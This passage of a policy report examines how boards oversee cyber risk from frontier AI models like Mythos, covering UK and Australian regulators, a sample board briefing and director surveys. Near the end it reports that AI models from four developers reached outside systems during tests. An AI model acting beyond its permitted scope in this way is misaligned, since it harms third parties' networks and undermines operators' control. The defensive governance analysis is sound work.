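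However, the Code gives no guidance on whether ten days is sensible, which leaves that difficult judgement to the board. Quarterly reporting is also slow for this purpose. If patching falls behind the day after a report, the directors may not find out for almost three months, unless the CISO tells them sooner through the regular dialogue the Code also recommends.

The loose wording about assurance matters more. Fourteen of the 22 actions begin with "gain assurance", which the glossary defines as having "confidence or verification" that controls work. A CISO's slide showing a green light can give directors confidence, but verification would take something like an internal auditor checking whether 50 randomly chosen servers have the patch. Because the definition accepts either, a board that stops at the slide can still believe it has followed the Code.

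The Code is voluntary, and no regulator checks whether companies follow it. It may still matter after an attack, because the government describes the Code and Cyber Essentials together as the minimum an organisation should have in place. Shareholders could reasonably ask why a large company's board had not met a published minimum that two sets of ministers had drawn to its attention.

### The Cyber Resilience Pledge

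A week after the April letter, the UK government announced that Jarvis would invite organisations to sign a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge. The pledge turned the three requests of October 2025 into commitments with deadlines. The UK government's *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge Information Pack* (2026) gives a company one month after its chair or chief executive signs to register for Early Warning, and two months to publish its declaration and join an online tool that shows which suppliers hold Cyber Essentials. Every board member must take the NCSC's training within three months, and the company publishes a progress report after a year.

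Signatories also promise to carry out all 22 actions in the Code and to give the board an audit of Cyber Essentials across their entire supply chain, which is a lot of work for a company with thousands of suppliers. But signatories do not have to hold Cyber Essentials themselves, although Kendall and Jarvis had just asked every business to get it.

There is no formal way to check that companies keep these promises. Officials can see whether a company has registered for the two online services, and they may remove one that has not. They have no similar way to see whether a company's board set a risk appetite or read the audit.

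Kendall launched the pledge at 10 Downing Street on 7 July 2026 with 70 founding signatories. The Record's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* found that fewer than 15 of them belonged to the FTSE 350, or about 4% of the index. Those that did included the insurer Aviva, the London Stock Exchange Group and Marks & Spencer. Another 20 were strategic government suppliers, invited through a separate charter for companies that deliver critical public services. The technology department did not answer when asked whether signing would affect these suppliers' chances of winning contracts, so they may have had an incentive to sign that the other 50 did not.

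The UK government added ten organisations, mostly small firms, to its official list of signatories, the *Cyber Resilience Pledge* (2026), on 10 July. It added 25 more on 20 July (UK government, 2026), including Tesco, Harrods and the outsourcing company Serco, though most were small technology and security businesses. By 15 September the total had passed 140, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026). The total had doubled since the launch ten weeks earlier, but the newsletter does not give a separate figure for the FTSE 350, the companies whose chairs had received a personal letter.

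### Why so few large companies signed

Ministers wrote to 350 companies by name, and about eight months later at least 335 of them had not signed a document that repeats the ministers' requests. The obvious interpretation is that executives ignored the appeal.

That reading is too harsh about the timing. In their October letter, ministers requested a reply but did not ask anyone to sign anything. The pledge did not exist until April, so companies had less than three months before the launch. A large company might need that long to get such a commitment past its lawyers and onto a board agenda. The number of replies to the October letter would be a fairer measure of whether chairs had paid attention to it, but the information pack calls industry's response "excellent" without giving that number.

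The FTSE 350 count also excludes some big organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Launches Cyber Resilience Pledge, Claiming 60+ Signatories* lists Nationwide, Microsoft UK and Deloitte among the signatories. None can be in the index, because Nationwide is owned by its members, Microsoft UK by its American parent and Deloitte by its partners.

Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, thought the number was low but told The Record he would be surprised if most FTSE 350 companies did not already meet an equivalent standard. He asked why they would bother with Cyber Essentials when many hold certificates that cover far more.

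He is probably right about the companies' own systems. But the pledge calls for signatories to look at their suppliers' certificates, and a company's own certificate is no evidence of security at the firm that runs its payroll. The October letter reported that only 14% of British businesses assess the risks from their immediate suppliers. The share must be higher in the FTSE 350, but it would have to be far higher for most of those companies to have audited their entire supply chains. A company may still have a good supplier scheme of its own, and the pledge lets boards rely on other forms of assurance.

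There is also some evidence against assuming that large companies are well governed. The law firm RPC's *New Cyber Governance Code launches to protect businesses* noted in 2025 that a third of large businesses had no formal cyber strategy. But "large" in such surveys usually starts at 250 employees, and many FTSE 350 companies have tens of thousands, so the figure shows only that the assumption needs checking.

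Legal caution may explain as much as either reading. A signatory publicly promises to implement everything in the Code and then reports on itself every year. If attackers later get in through a supplier that the audit missed, claimants and journalists could quote that promise. A careful general counsel could therefore advise a company to implement the whole Code without signing up to it.

### What a signature measures

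Some companies that signed the pledge had reasons to do so apart from the ministers' letter. Marks & Spencer lost hundreds of millions of pounds to an attack in 2025, so its directors already had reason to think about security. The Record pointed out that the pledge fits closely with what the small consultancies on the list sell. The total number of signatories gives each of these consultancies the same weight as a large company such as Tesco.

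The wording doesn't distinguish companies either, because they all sign the same text. The engineering firm Mott MacDonald's *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge* follows the government's template almost word for word. It shows that the firm has made the commitments but not how much it had to change to meet them. The information pack warns against treating a signature as an admission that a company had not already been doing what it pledges.

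A signature shows, at most, that a chief executive or chair gave the subject some attention once. It could lead to more, because the pledge puts training and an audit on the board's calendar, and research on executive attention suggests that a warning needs regular business of this kind to have a lasting effect. The government could publish better evidence than the number of signatories. The founding signatories' directors should all have finished their training by early October, and officials planned to confirm that they had. The first annual updates, due in July 2027, would be better evidence than the signatures if they gave each company's median time to install a critical patch in the current and previous years.

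### Early Warning and Cyber Essentials

The other two requests ought to show up in official statistics, but the available figure for Early Warning doesn't measure how many organisations registered. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that the service alerted 8,500 organisations to a suspected compromise in the year to 31 August 2026. Because this counts only organisations with signs of trouble on their networks, it might not have changed even if a thousand well-defended companies had registered because of the letters. Monthly registrations from the summer of 2025 onwards would show whether either letter had an effect.

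Certifiers awarded 59,090 Cyber Essentials certificates in the year to 31 March 2026 and 61,430 in the year to 30 June. The two years share nine months, so certifiers must have awarded 2,340 more certificates in April to June 2026 than in April to June 2025. An average quarter brings about 15,000, so the spring after the open letter was up by roughly 16% on the spring before.

That is a real increase, and its timing is consistent with the April letter having had an effect. But the scheme was already growing, and without comparable figures from before October 2025, we can't tell whether growth sped up. Large customers had also been asking suppliers for the certificate, as the October letter encouraged them to. A small firm that got certified in May may have been responding to a government letter, news about Mythos or a customer's contract. If contracts were the main reason, the October letter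 may have led to more certifications through a few large buyers than the April letter did by addressing everyone.

### The NCSC's warnings

In May 2026 the NCSC warned companies to prepare for a rush of software updates. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, wrote in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* that AI was exposing the world's "technical debt", the backlog of technical problems that organisations build up by putting short-term gains ahead of resilience. The updates would come as software makers repaired the newly found flaws. According to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the agency advised organisations to deal with internet-facing systems first, automate updates where possible, prepare to patch more often, and accept that some old technology may no longer be viable.

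This warning is more useful to a board than either ministerial letter because it concerns capacity. Suppose a company has a seven-day limit for critical patches and enough staff to test and install 50 a week. It meets the limit in a normal week, when 30 arrive. Then 150 arrive on one Monday. Even working at full speed, the staff need three weeks to finish them, so 100 patches miss the limit although nobody has been negligent. The directors have to decide beforehand whether to pay for more automation, which systems to patch first, and which old systems to retire.

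British officials were less consistent about when the danger would arrive. In June the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expected attackers to be using AI at scale by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026). The same month the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin). The statements concern slightly different things, but a finance director could use Horne's date to put off spending until the next budget. In late November the NCSC reported a rise in AI-driven attacks, which makes the shorter timetable look safer to plan around.

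The NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November, came closest to discussing patch windows. It found that even hackers linked to hostile states often got in through flaws for which victims had not installed available patches in good time. Horne blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap", such as running systems past the end of their supported life and delaying upgrades to save money. Executives and boards make these budget decisions. He said that leaders who failed to act would one day have to explain themselves to investors, customers and staff.

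According to Constantin, the review counts 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to 31 August, of which 337 needed the NCSC's support and 80 were nationally significant. That is about 1.5 nationally significant incidents a week, fewer than the several a week that officials had spoken of in the spring. The agency may have changed how it classifies incidents, or the spring may have been unusually bad. For large organisations, 88% of incidents began through a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or a remote service. A board could ask for one figure on each of these four routes.

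The government also no longer relies only on persuasion. Martin describes a planned £70 million centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. If it works, the NCSC could tell a company about a particular flaw in one of its own systems, which its board would find far harder to postpone discussing than a general warning.

### Ofcom's follow-up

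Kendall and Jarvis had said that regulators would issue advice to their own sectors. Ofcom, the communications regulator, did so within six days. On 21 April its group director for infrastructure, Natalie Black, wrote to companies that the law classes as operators of essential services. Her letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), told them to assess the risks from frontier AI models and act on them "in line with your security duties". She expected their measures to be consistent with the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, a more demanding standard than Cyber Essentials, and said that Ofcom would contact them to review progress.

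Black was calmer than the ministers about the technology. They had called Mythos "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any model the AI Security Institute had tested before. She summarised the same evaluation as finding it "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. Her letter is harder to ignore, though, because she told the recipients that their existing legal duties covered the new risk. If Ofcom later finds that an operator made no assessment, the operator cannot defend itself by saying that the government's advice was voluntary.

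Her letter does not mention boards, and Ofcom left the companies to work out what counts as appropriate. The financial regulators' joint statement in May similarly reached companies that already had a supervisor. A supermarket or a carmaker has no equivalent regulator to check its cyber security after a ministerial letter.

### From appeals to legal duties

Parliament considered the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill for much of 2026. The bill would extend legal duties to more companies. Regulated organisations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72, and data centres and companies that manage other firms' technology would also have to tell affected customers (Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026)). Fines could reach £17 million or 4% of turnover. In October the government added an amendment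 meant to help it understand how AI-related incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, with the bill due back in the Lords on 7 December.

SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill* describes amendments to the bill, backed by Baronesses Kidron and Ludford, that would have made senior executives personally liable in civil law. The peers cited rules for British finance and the EU's duties on management bodies. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, preferred to rely on company fines and on later regulations that would require board-level governance. Those regulations could turn parts of the voluntary Code into law, so their wording will matter more to directors than most of the bill.

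The sharpest criticism came on 16 November from the Lords National Resilience Committee, which had examined national resilience as a whole. The committee wrote in *Are we ready?* that the government "appears complacent" and the country is underprepared. It thought the bill's baseline requirements were useful but the bill's scope was limited (Martin's *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (2026)). It also wanted resilience requirements for businesses, with statutory duties for essential ones (National Resilience Committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026)). The Cabinet Office replied that the government was already working to build resilience across society.

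The government's own delays gave the critics some support. In April Kendall and Jarvis told boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting and promised a National Cyber Action Plan "shortly". Officials had first meant to publish it by the end of 2025. Martin (2026) reports in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* that they missed dates in July and mid-November and were then aiming for 9 December.

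MacColl saw a familiar pattern in British policy, in which a code of practice leads to a voluntary pledge, and low uptake of the pledge then gives ministers a reason to legislate. The pledge figures are too ambiguous to justify legislation, but the argument for a basic duty on large companies does not depend on them. If most of the FTSE 350 does not yet meet an equivalent standard, two letters and a pledge have failed to persuade those companies. If most of them already do, a legal duty would add little burden beyond paperwork, which the law could limit by accepting equivalent certificates, as the pledge does.

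A better argument is that the company attacked does not bear all the losses. Constantin reports that Jaguar Land Rover put the direct cost of its 2025 attack at about £196 million, and that the NCSC thought the attack had contributed to national growth of only 0.1% that quarter. Suppliers, workers and customers bore losses that never appeared in the carmaker's accounts. A board that weighs only its own company's losses will spend less on security than is best for the country, however well informed and attentive it is. A letter can inform the board, but it cannot make the company treat other people's losses as its own. Whitehouse argued similarly in 2025 that software makers lacked strong enough commercial incentives to build secure products. The government now plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches that insecure products cause.

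However, legislation is slow. The bill has been in preparation for more than five years, and The Record reported in July that enforcement was unlikely before 2028. Any time limit in days that Parliament wrote into an Act would be out of date by then. Peers also warned that the reporting rules could overwhelm regulators with paperwork, and a duty that regulators lack the staff to enforce is not much better than a pledge. For a business with 20 employees, free advice and a cheap certificate are probably still the right approach.

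The objection about speed supports putting the duty in law and the deadlines in guidance. Ofcom could respond to Mythos in six days because the duty already existed and only the advice had to change. The bill would give regulators similar power over more companies, but mainly those that run essential services or the technology behind them. It would not ordinarily cover carmakers or clothing and food retailers, so companies like Jaguar Land Rover and Marks & Spencer would still decide how long to leave a known flaw unfixed.

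## Australian guidance on briefing a board

British ministers told boards to take frontier AI seriously but gave them little help in judging managers' responses. Australian officials focused on that problem, and by August 2026 they had published questions for directors to ask and examples of the evidence that should support the answers. Like the British, they did not specify how many days installing a patch should take, but their material makes it much easier for directors to notice what a briefing leaves out.

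### Two regulators' letters

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and superannuation (retirement savings) funds. In late 2025 it looked at how some of the largest were using AI. All were adopting it and their boards were keen on the benefits, but many boards were still developing the technical literacy to challenge managers on the risks. APRA (2026) also noted "an overreliance on vendor presentations and summaries" and too little examination of how a model might behave unpredictably or affect critical operations.

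Even an accurate vendor presentation can be a poor basis for oversight, because the vendor may not know which of the company's services depend on its product and wants to keep the contract. Directors need to hear from someone who knows the company, such as the CISO or an internal auditor. However, APRA found that many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to examine AI, so a board that gave up vendor presentations might not have had a better source.

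These findings mostly concern how boards oversaw their own companies' use of AI, and they predate Claude Mythos Preview. APRA did not publish how many boards had each weakness, but its staff assessed the boards from outside, which makes the findings more reliable than directors' self-ratings. APRA also found that companies' patching timetables did not consistently match the faster threat, and that companies struggled to fix flaws as quickly as they found them.

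In a letter dated 30 April 2026, APRA told boards to learn enough about AI to challenge managers, and to agree on clear triggers for action when an AI system does not work as expected. It also called for timely patching and said it would pursue enforcement where appropriate.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, followed on 8 May, when its commissioner, Simone Constant, wrote to every licensed financial firm that "the clock is at a minute to midnight". Claims Journal's *Australia Regulator Calls for Urgent Cybersecurity Action to Counter Mythos* (2026) reports that she had found firms' preparedness varied widely. ASIC listed twelve steps, including patching promptly and reviewing how the firm manages patches, given the difficulties that daily patching might cause for testing and governance. ASIC did not require daily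 patching, but even raising the possibility goes well beyond the 14-day limit in Britain's Cyber Essentials. A board could usefully ask how many critical patches the company can test and install in one day.

The most practical part of ASIC's letter is its requirement that firms table it at their board and risk committees. Bessent and Powell had relied on bank chief executives to pass their warning on, and British ministers did not ask readers of their April letter to reply. ASIC's requirement puts the warning in front of directors even if the chief executive thinks it contains nothing new.

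It would be risky for a firm to comply merely by attaching the letter to 300 pages of board papers and recording that directors had noted it. The law firm Ashurst's briefing, *APRA and ASIC Sound the AI Alarm for Boards and Executives*, advises directors to ask managers hard questions and to make sure the reports and minutes show that they did. ASIC had also just won a case against the broker FIIG Securities over cyber security failures. *The clock is at a minute to midnight* (Steenkamp, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a $2.5 million outcome. According to Ashurst, it was the first civil penalty for such failures under a financial firm's general licence obligations.

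### Four questions for management

On 5 August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government agency that defends Australian organisations against cyber attacks, and the Australian Institute of Company Directors published a guide for directors. It contains four "threshold questions" for boards to discuss with management, each with three narrower ones. The answers below come from an invented health insurer with 900,000 members, because the guide doesn't include model answers.

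The first question is how vulnerable the organisation is to AI-enabled attacks. A useful answer names an assumption that has changed and explains the consequence. Suppose the insurer chose a 14-day patching limit in 2023 because it expected attackers to need two weeks to build an exploit. If its CISO now expects them to need two days, directors can see that the limit needs review. An evasive answer, such as "We are monitoring the threat, and our risk rating remains amber," omits the assumptions behind the rating, which the guide tells boards to ask about.

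The guide's next question is where minor weaknesses could combine into a major incident. Companies often rank flaws one at a time by severity, but the Australian Signals Directorate warns that frontier models can chain several low-severity flaws into a serious break-in. "We are tracking all critical vulnerabilities" therefore does not answer the question, even if it is true. At the insurer, a supplier's account has more access than it needs, an internal server has an old flaw of medium severity, and the backups use the same passwords as the server. None of these would reach the board on its own, but together they give an attacker a route from the supplier to members' health records, and then to the backups that the insurer would need for recovery. A useful answer describes a route like this and explains where the company will block it.

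The third question is whether the company has control of its security fundamentals, "such as adherence with a recognised cyber security framework". This wording makes the question the easiest to dodge, since a manager can answer that the company holds a certificate. A certificate shows that certain systems met a standard when an assessor examined them. The board also needs to know which systems the assessor did not examine, which are too old to patch, and when the company will replace those. One of the narrower questions is whether the company is delaying repairs because a weakness seems minor. This is the guide's closest question to the patch window, and a proper answer lists the open flaws and their ages.

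Finally, boards should ask whether the business could keep operating during a serious incident. An answer such as "We have a tested recovery plan" leaves out when the plan was tested, what the test covered and whether it worked. The insurer's directors should hear how many hours recovery took compared with the target, what failed, and whether a member could still get approval for surgery while the claims system was down. They need this information even if the company's patching is excellent, because patching does not prevent zero-day attacks.

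Directors who receive four answers without any bad news in them should ask for the figures underneath.

### The order of urgency

The guide sorts its recommended strategies by how soon boards should press for them.

| Horizon | Strategies | Examples of action |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Secure the systems attackers can reach; reduce software vulnerabilities | Remove unneeded services; install patches within set times, or automatically where disruption would be small |
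| Short term | Replace old systems; strengthen logins; restrict access; prepare for incidents | Use compensating controls until an old system goes; search code and shared files for exposed keys |
| Medium term | Adopt AI for defence | Use AI to look for flaws in software before its release |
| Longer term | Modernise | Design systems that expose fewer services |

The order is mostly sensible. It puts ordinary repairs before AI defence tools, which should discourage a board from responding to an AI threat mainly by buying an AI product.

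However, two of the short-term items should start earlier. The NCSC warned that an attacker's AI agent can find a forgotten key in minutes, and a company can begin searching for exposed keys this week. Preparing for incidents includes deciding who may shut down a system, which takes a board perhaps an hour. Directors should use the time horizons as a guide to where most of the money goes first, and have quick, inexpensive tasks done immediately.

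The guide gives no dates for any horizon. It recommends "defined risk-based timeframes" for patching, so management still has to propose specific timeframes and the board has to agree to them.

### What the roundtables added

APRA and ASIC held nine industry roundtables in June and July, with support from the Australian Signals Directorate. More than 600 people attended from over 380 entities, including banks, insurers, mortgage brokers and important suppliers. According to APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), participants thought that unclear authority during an incident could be as disruptive as a technical weakness.

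Participants wanted boards to decide beforehand who may order a system to be disconnected, what to recover first and what to tell customers, because an attack can move quickly. Suppose the insurer's staff detect an intruder in the claims portal at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Disconnecting the portal would stop the theft of health records but also stop members from claiming. If nobody knows who may order that, the staff will spend hours telephoning executives while an AI agent copies files.

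The regulators turned the discussions into questions for boards, and set beside them the evidence that would show a company is prepared.

| Area | Example question | Evidence of preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Has the company made its key shutdown and recovery decisions before an incident? | Clear authority, crisis exercises, and signs that frontier AI has changed a decision |
| Cyber fundamentals | Can the company find and repair critical flaws quickly enough? | Repairs within acceptable times and tested backups |
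| Dependencies | What happens if a common provider fails? | Maps of suppliers and tested fallback arrangements |
| Collective resilience | Does the company work with others on shared risks? | Participation in joint exercises and information sharing |

The evidence column is more useful than the questions, many of which directors could have found elsewhere. For governance, APRA and ASIC look for evidence that frontier AI "has influenced governance, risk appetite or investment decisions". A company secretary can check this in an afternoon by reading the minutes since April. If the board has received three presentations on Mythos and changed nothing, it has followed the issue but exercised little oversight. If it had good reasons to change nothing, the minutes should include them.

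Participants reported that boards had become more engaged, and for many of them the "crystallising moment" was Anthropic's own post about the risks of Mythos. Because participants credited the company that built the model, this bears on whether official warnings change what executives pay attention to. But Anthropic's announcement came 23 days before APRA's letter and 31 days before ASIC's, so both regulators were writing to people who had already heard the news. The letters may have had a different effect, prompting boards that were merely worried to put the subject on their agendas. APRA had criticised these boards for relying on vendors' presentations, so it is a little awkward that they were prompted by another vendor's post, although the AI Security Institute's independent tests supported that vendor's claims.

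The roundtables are a better source of questions than of evidence about how companies behave. Participants chose to attend, so they were probably more interested in the subject than those who stayed away. Their regulators also attended, so a firm with a year-old vulnerability in its payment system had little reason to mention it in front of APRA. The regulators wrote the summary and did not count how many participants held each view.

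### A sample two-page briefing

The insurer's CISO could combine the guide and the regulators' evidence tests in a short paper like this one, dated 1 September 2026. All the details are invented.

| Part | What the paper tells the board |
|---|---|
| Changed assumptions | The board set a 14-day limit for critical patches in 2023, when management expected attackers to need two weeks to build an exploit. Management now assumes two days. The median critical patch took nine days last quarter, so a typical system was open to a working exploit for about seven days. Under the old assumption, that figure was zero. |
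| Most exposed services | The online claims portal faces the internet and holds health records. If it fails, the call centre can handle a fifth of normal claims. Hospital payments depend on one supplier. Staff remote access offers a route into both. |
| Oldest open flaws | Claims archive, 212 days: the patch breaks the link to hospital billing, and the chief operating officer has renewed the exception twice. Remote-access gateway, 33 days: the head of infrastructure will patch it on 12 September, and extra monitoring is the only compensating control. Document scanner: no patch exists because the maker has closed, so only six employees can reach it. The company installed 41 of 46 critical patches on time last quarter. |
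| Supplier gaps | Of 22 suppliers behind critical services, 15 have disclosed how fast they patch, four declined and three have not replied. The hospital payments supplier is one of the three. Replacing it would take five months. |
| Recovery test | On 8 August staff restored the claims system from backups in 61 hours, against a target of 24. Two of nine databases failed at the first attempt. Internal audit watched the test. Nobody has yet tested the loss of claims and payments together. |
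| Decisions requested | 1. Cut the limit for internet-facing systems to five days from 1 November, at A$1.4 million a year. Without the money, management can commit to ten days. 2. Renew the claims archive exception until its replacement arrives in December, or switch the archive off now and make staff look up old claims by hand. 3. Allow the CISO to disconnect the portal during an attack if the chief executive does not answer within 15 minutes. |
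| Next update | 13 October. Management will tell the chair within a day if an attacker uses any flaw listed here, or if another critical flaw passes its limit. |

With a chart of patching times over the past year, this fills about two pages. It omits the number of attacks that the company's tools blocked, a popular figure that is always large and excludes the attacks they missed. It reports the oldest flaws as well as the average. If it had given only the respectable figure of 41 of 46 patches installed on time, the board would not have learned about the archive that has been open since February.

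Each request is specific enough for the directors to approve or refuse, and the first two also give a cost or an alternative. The claims archive is the hardest decision because renewing the exception means accepting a known flaw for another three months. A proper risk acceptance would also need more detail than a summary can hold.

The paper's main weakness is that the CISO reports on their own work. An internal auditor should check a sample of the patching figures at least once a year, as one did with the recovery test. The company should also restrict who receives the paper, because a list of the company's oldest open flaws would be very useful to an attacker.

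### How other lists of questions compare

*What Mythos-Class Capabilities Mean for the Boardroom* (McManus and Pollard, 2026), published in the magazine of the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), lists ten questions. They cover many of the same topics as the Australian guide, including old code, patching speed and suppliers, but also gaps in the company's cyber insurance and directors' own liability, which the guide omits. McManus and Pollard expect insurers to require evidence of faster patching as a condition of cover. If they are right, the sample briefing needs a line on insurance in any year when the policy is due for renewal.

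The ten questions don't cover whether the company has tested its recovery, although the article recommends such a test elsewhere. The article also tells directors that Mythos "is not a hacking tool" but a system for discovering vulnerabilities. This is misleading, because Anthropic restricted the model largely for its ability to turn flaws into working attacks. Directors who believed this description might prepare for more patches without understanding why their company has less time to install each one. Pollard is a partner at Control Risks, a consultancy that supports NACD financially, and the article represents the two men's own views.

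Bob Zukis, who runs the Digital Directors Network, and Jesse Webb, a CISO, focus more on capacity in *What Corporate Boards Need to Know and Do About Anthropic’s Mythos*. They want managers to show how they check, rank, assign and repair each newly found flaw, or formally accept it as an exception. They compare AI flaw-finding to better medical scans, which at first made disease seem more common and led to some unnecessary treatment. Similarly, if the insurer starts using an AI scanner and the count of open flaws in its board report triples, its systems are no worse than before. The board should worry if the insurer then repairs flaws more slowly than it finds them.

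Zukis and Webb also want boards to approve repair plans and timelines. Approving the order of individual repairs, as well as a time limit, would draw directors into management's work, and there is slight evidence that this does harm. Khawar reports in *Where Is Cyber Security Heading?* that firms whose boards had taken over cyber strategy felt less able to manage a major incident without outside help. However, the sample in Verdantix's *Global Corporate Survey 2026* was only 102 security leaders, and those boards may have taken over because the firms were already weak.

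*Board and management briefing*, by Bloch, Guyot and colleagues at the Australian law firm Allens, lists 20 questions for boards. One is whether the company documents its reasons for repairing some flaws before others, in case of a lawsuit or an investigation. Others are which suppliers belong to Project Glasswing and whether a newly found flaw triggers a duty to notify a regulator. The most original question is how the company stops staff who use AI testing tools from accidentally scanning or attacking somebody else's network. This concern is real, because models from four AI developers reached outside systems during tests over the summer.

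A half-hour meeting allows 90 seconds for each of twenty questions. A board would do better to get written answers to the lawyers' list between meetings and use the meetings for the four Australian questions. Good records may protect directors in court, especially under American case law on oversight, but protecting customers requires fixing the flaws.

### How briefings work in practice

Several organisations surveyed directors or security staff in 2026. *Boards confident on cybersecurity, AI oversight, but tech changes outpace readiness* (Geller, 2026) describes a survey of American directors about oversight by the advisory firm BDO. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) covers the skills that boards lack. IANS's *New Report Reveals Key Gaps in Board-CISO Strategic Dialogue on Cyber Risks* (2026) covers a survey of both directors and CISOs.

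Security staff answered the other surveys. ISACA, a professional association for technology audit and security workers, publishes an annual study. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the study's main results, and ISACA's *What’s the state of cybersecurity in the coming year?* gives the sample size. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) describes the association's separate poll on AI. Deloitte's *Future of cyber survey report 5th edition* reports which defences organisations say they have put in place.

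| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDO, reported by Geller | More than 200 directors of US companies, June 2026 | Does the board have a clear framework for overseeing AI adoption and cyber risk? | 80% said yes |
| PwC | About 600 directors of US public companies | Which skills does the board need to strengthen? (up to three) | 71% chose AI |
| IANS, directors | 17 directors, December 2025 | How well does the CISO explain the effect of evolving threats? | 47% said satisfactorily or better |
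| IANS, CISOs | 663 CISOs in North America, 2025 | Do you update the board regularly? | 95% said yes |
| ISACA's annual study, reported by Mascellino | More than 1,800 cyber security professionals | Has the organisation run exercises for AI-related incidents? | 71% had run none |
| ISACA's AI poll | More than 3,400 professionals in audit, security and related fields | Could the organisation investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators? | 43% were highly confident |
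| Deloitte | 1,058 respondents | How far has the organisation implemented a list of security actions? | On average, 70% said to a large or very large extent |

Boards hear from their CISOs often enough, but according to IANS the CISO gets roughly 30 minutes and directors mostly listen. For 35% of boards, only a committee hears the update. Directors were happier with reports on regulation, which 82% rated satisfactory or excellent, than with reports on new threats. The sample had only 17 directors, however, so 82% is fourteen people. The result fits what APRA saw at large Australian companies, but the sample is too small to support much of a conclusion alone. Both IANS surveys also predate Mythos, so some CISOs have presumably changed their briefings since.

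In the *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (Jaeger, 2026), four in five American directors said their board had a clear framework, yet nearly half thought board members needed cyber security expertise. These answers are compatible because a framework sets out who reports to whom, and a board can have an excellent one without understanding the reports. The directors expected keeping pace with AI and other new technology to be their biggest challenge.

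The insurance broker Willis found a similar gap. 70% of organisations build cyber into the risks their boards oversee, but only 46% feel the board understands whether security spending works (Recamara, 2026, *Seven in 10 boards now build cyber into enterprise risk*). When Gartner (2025) surveyed non-executive directors in spring 2025, only 10% were strongly confident that their companies had the right balance of protection and cost.

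Recruiting the missing expertise does not seem to be a priority for boards. In PwC's survey, 81% of directors called a candidate's fit with the board's culture very important, compared with 27% for specialist expertise in areas such as AI or cyber security. This may be reasonable, since the other directors can end up deferring to a lone specialist. Without one, though, directors have to learn enough to question the CISO themselves, and 71% of them think their boards' AI skills need to improve.

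### Confidence and readiness

Security staff describe less preparation than the directors' confidence would suggest. ISACA found that 71% of organisations had run no AI incident exercise, and Mascellino reports that 30% had not begun to address their response and only 3% had mature written procedures. If BDO's 80% and ISACA's 71% both held for one group of companies, at least 51% of them would have a clear oversight framework but no AI exercise, and many of their directors would believe the arrangements were sound although nobody had tested them.

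The two surveys covered different groups, however, as BDO surveyed American directors and ISACA surveyed security professionals in many countries. ISACA's question also covers more than fast exploits, since its exercises include AI-assisted fraud and employees' misuse of chatbots. A company that rehearses ransomware attacks every quarter but has no AI scenario falls within the 71%, though it may be better prepared than one that once held a discussion about deepfakes.

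Some of the other alarming figures show less than they seem to. ISACA's *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit* refers to AI-powered attacks, and a victim often cannot tell whether a person or a model typed the commands. The reassuring figures have problems too. Deloitte's 70% comes from people describing their own organisations' defences. The insurer in the sample briefing could truthfully have told Deloitte that it had backups, even though restoring them later took 61 hours.

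Money may explain part of the gap. Shepherd (2026), in *‘Idealistic but passive’ boards putting firms at greater risk of cyber attack*, reports that ISACA warned in November of "idealistic but passive" boards that acknowledge the importance of security without funding it. Among the European professionals in ISACA's 2026 study, 56% said their teams were understaffed and 55% said they were underfunded, though people in most departments would say the same. Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Organizations Have Unfilled Cybersecurity Positions* reports that 53% of respondents called their budgets too small a year earlier, before Mythos. The later figure covers only Europe, so the two do not show a trend, but they give no sign that security teams got the money they wanted after a year of warnings.

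Most of these surveys also come from organisations that sell advice, insurance or training to the people they survey, and so benefit when the results show a gap. None of the results in the table gives the number of days a company takes to install a critical patch, or compares a director's answer with the same company's records. APRA and ASIC could make that comparison, since they can ask a firm for both its board papers and its patching data. A director can make a simpler one by separately asking the chair of the risk committee and the engineer in charge of patching how old the company's oldest critical flaw is.

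## US court cases on directors' duty to oversee cyber risk

US shareholders can sue directors who ignore warnings about a serious risk. Shareholders of the hotel company Marriott and the software company SolarWinds did so after major breaches, but Delaware judges dismissed both suits before trial. Under Delaware law, directors are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith. This is much harder to prove than carelessness, and a public warning about AI is weak evidence of bad faith.

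### The oversight duty in Delaware law

Most large American public companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties wherever the companies do business. Shareholders usually bring oversight claims as derivative suits, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

Three decisions established directors' oversight duty, which requires them to set up a system for reporting serious risks and to respond to its warnings. The first, in 1996, concerned Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million over allegations that it rewarded doctors for referrals. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reasonable reporting system. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable.

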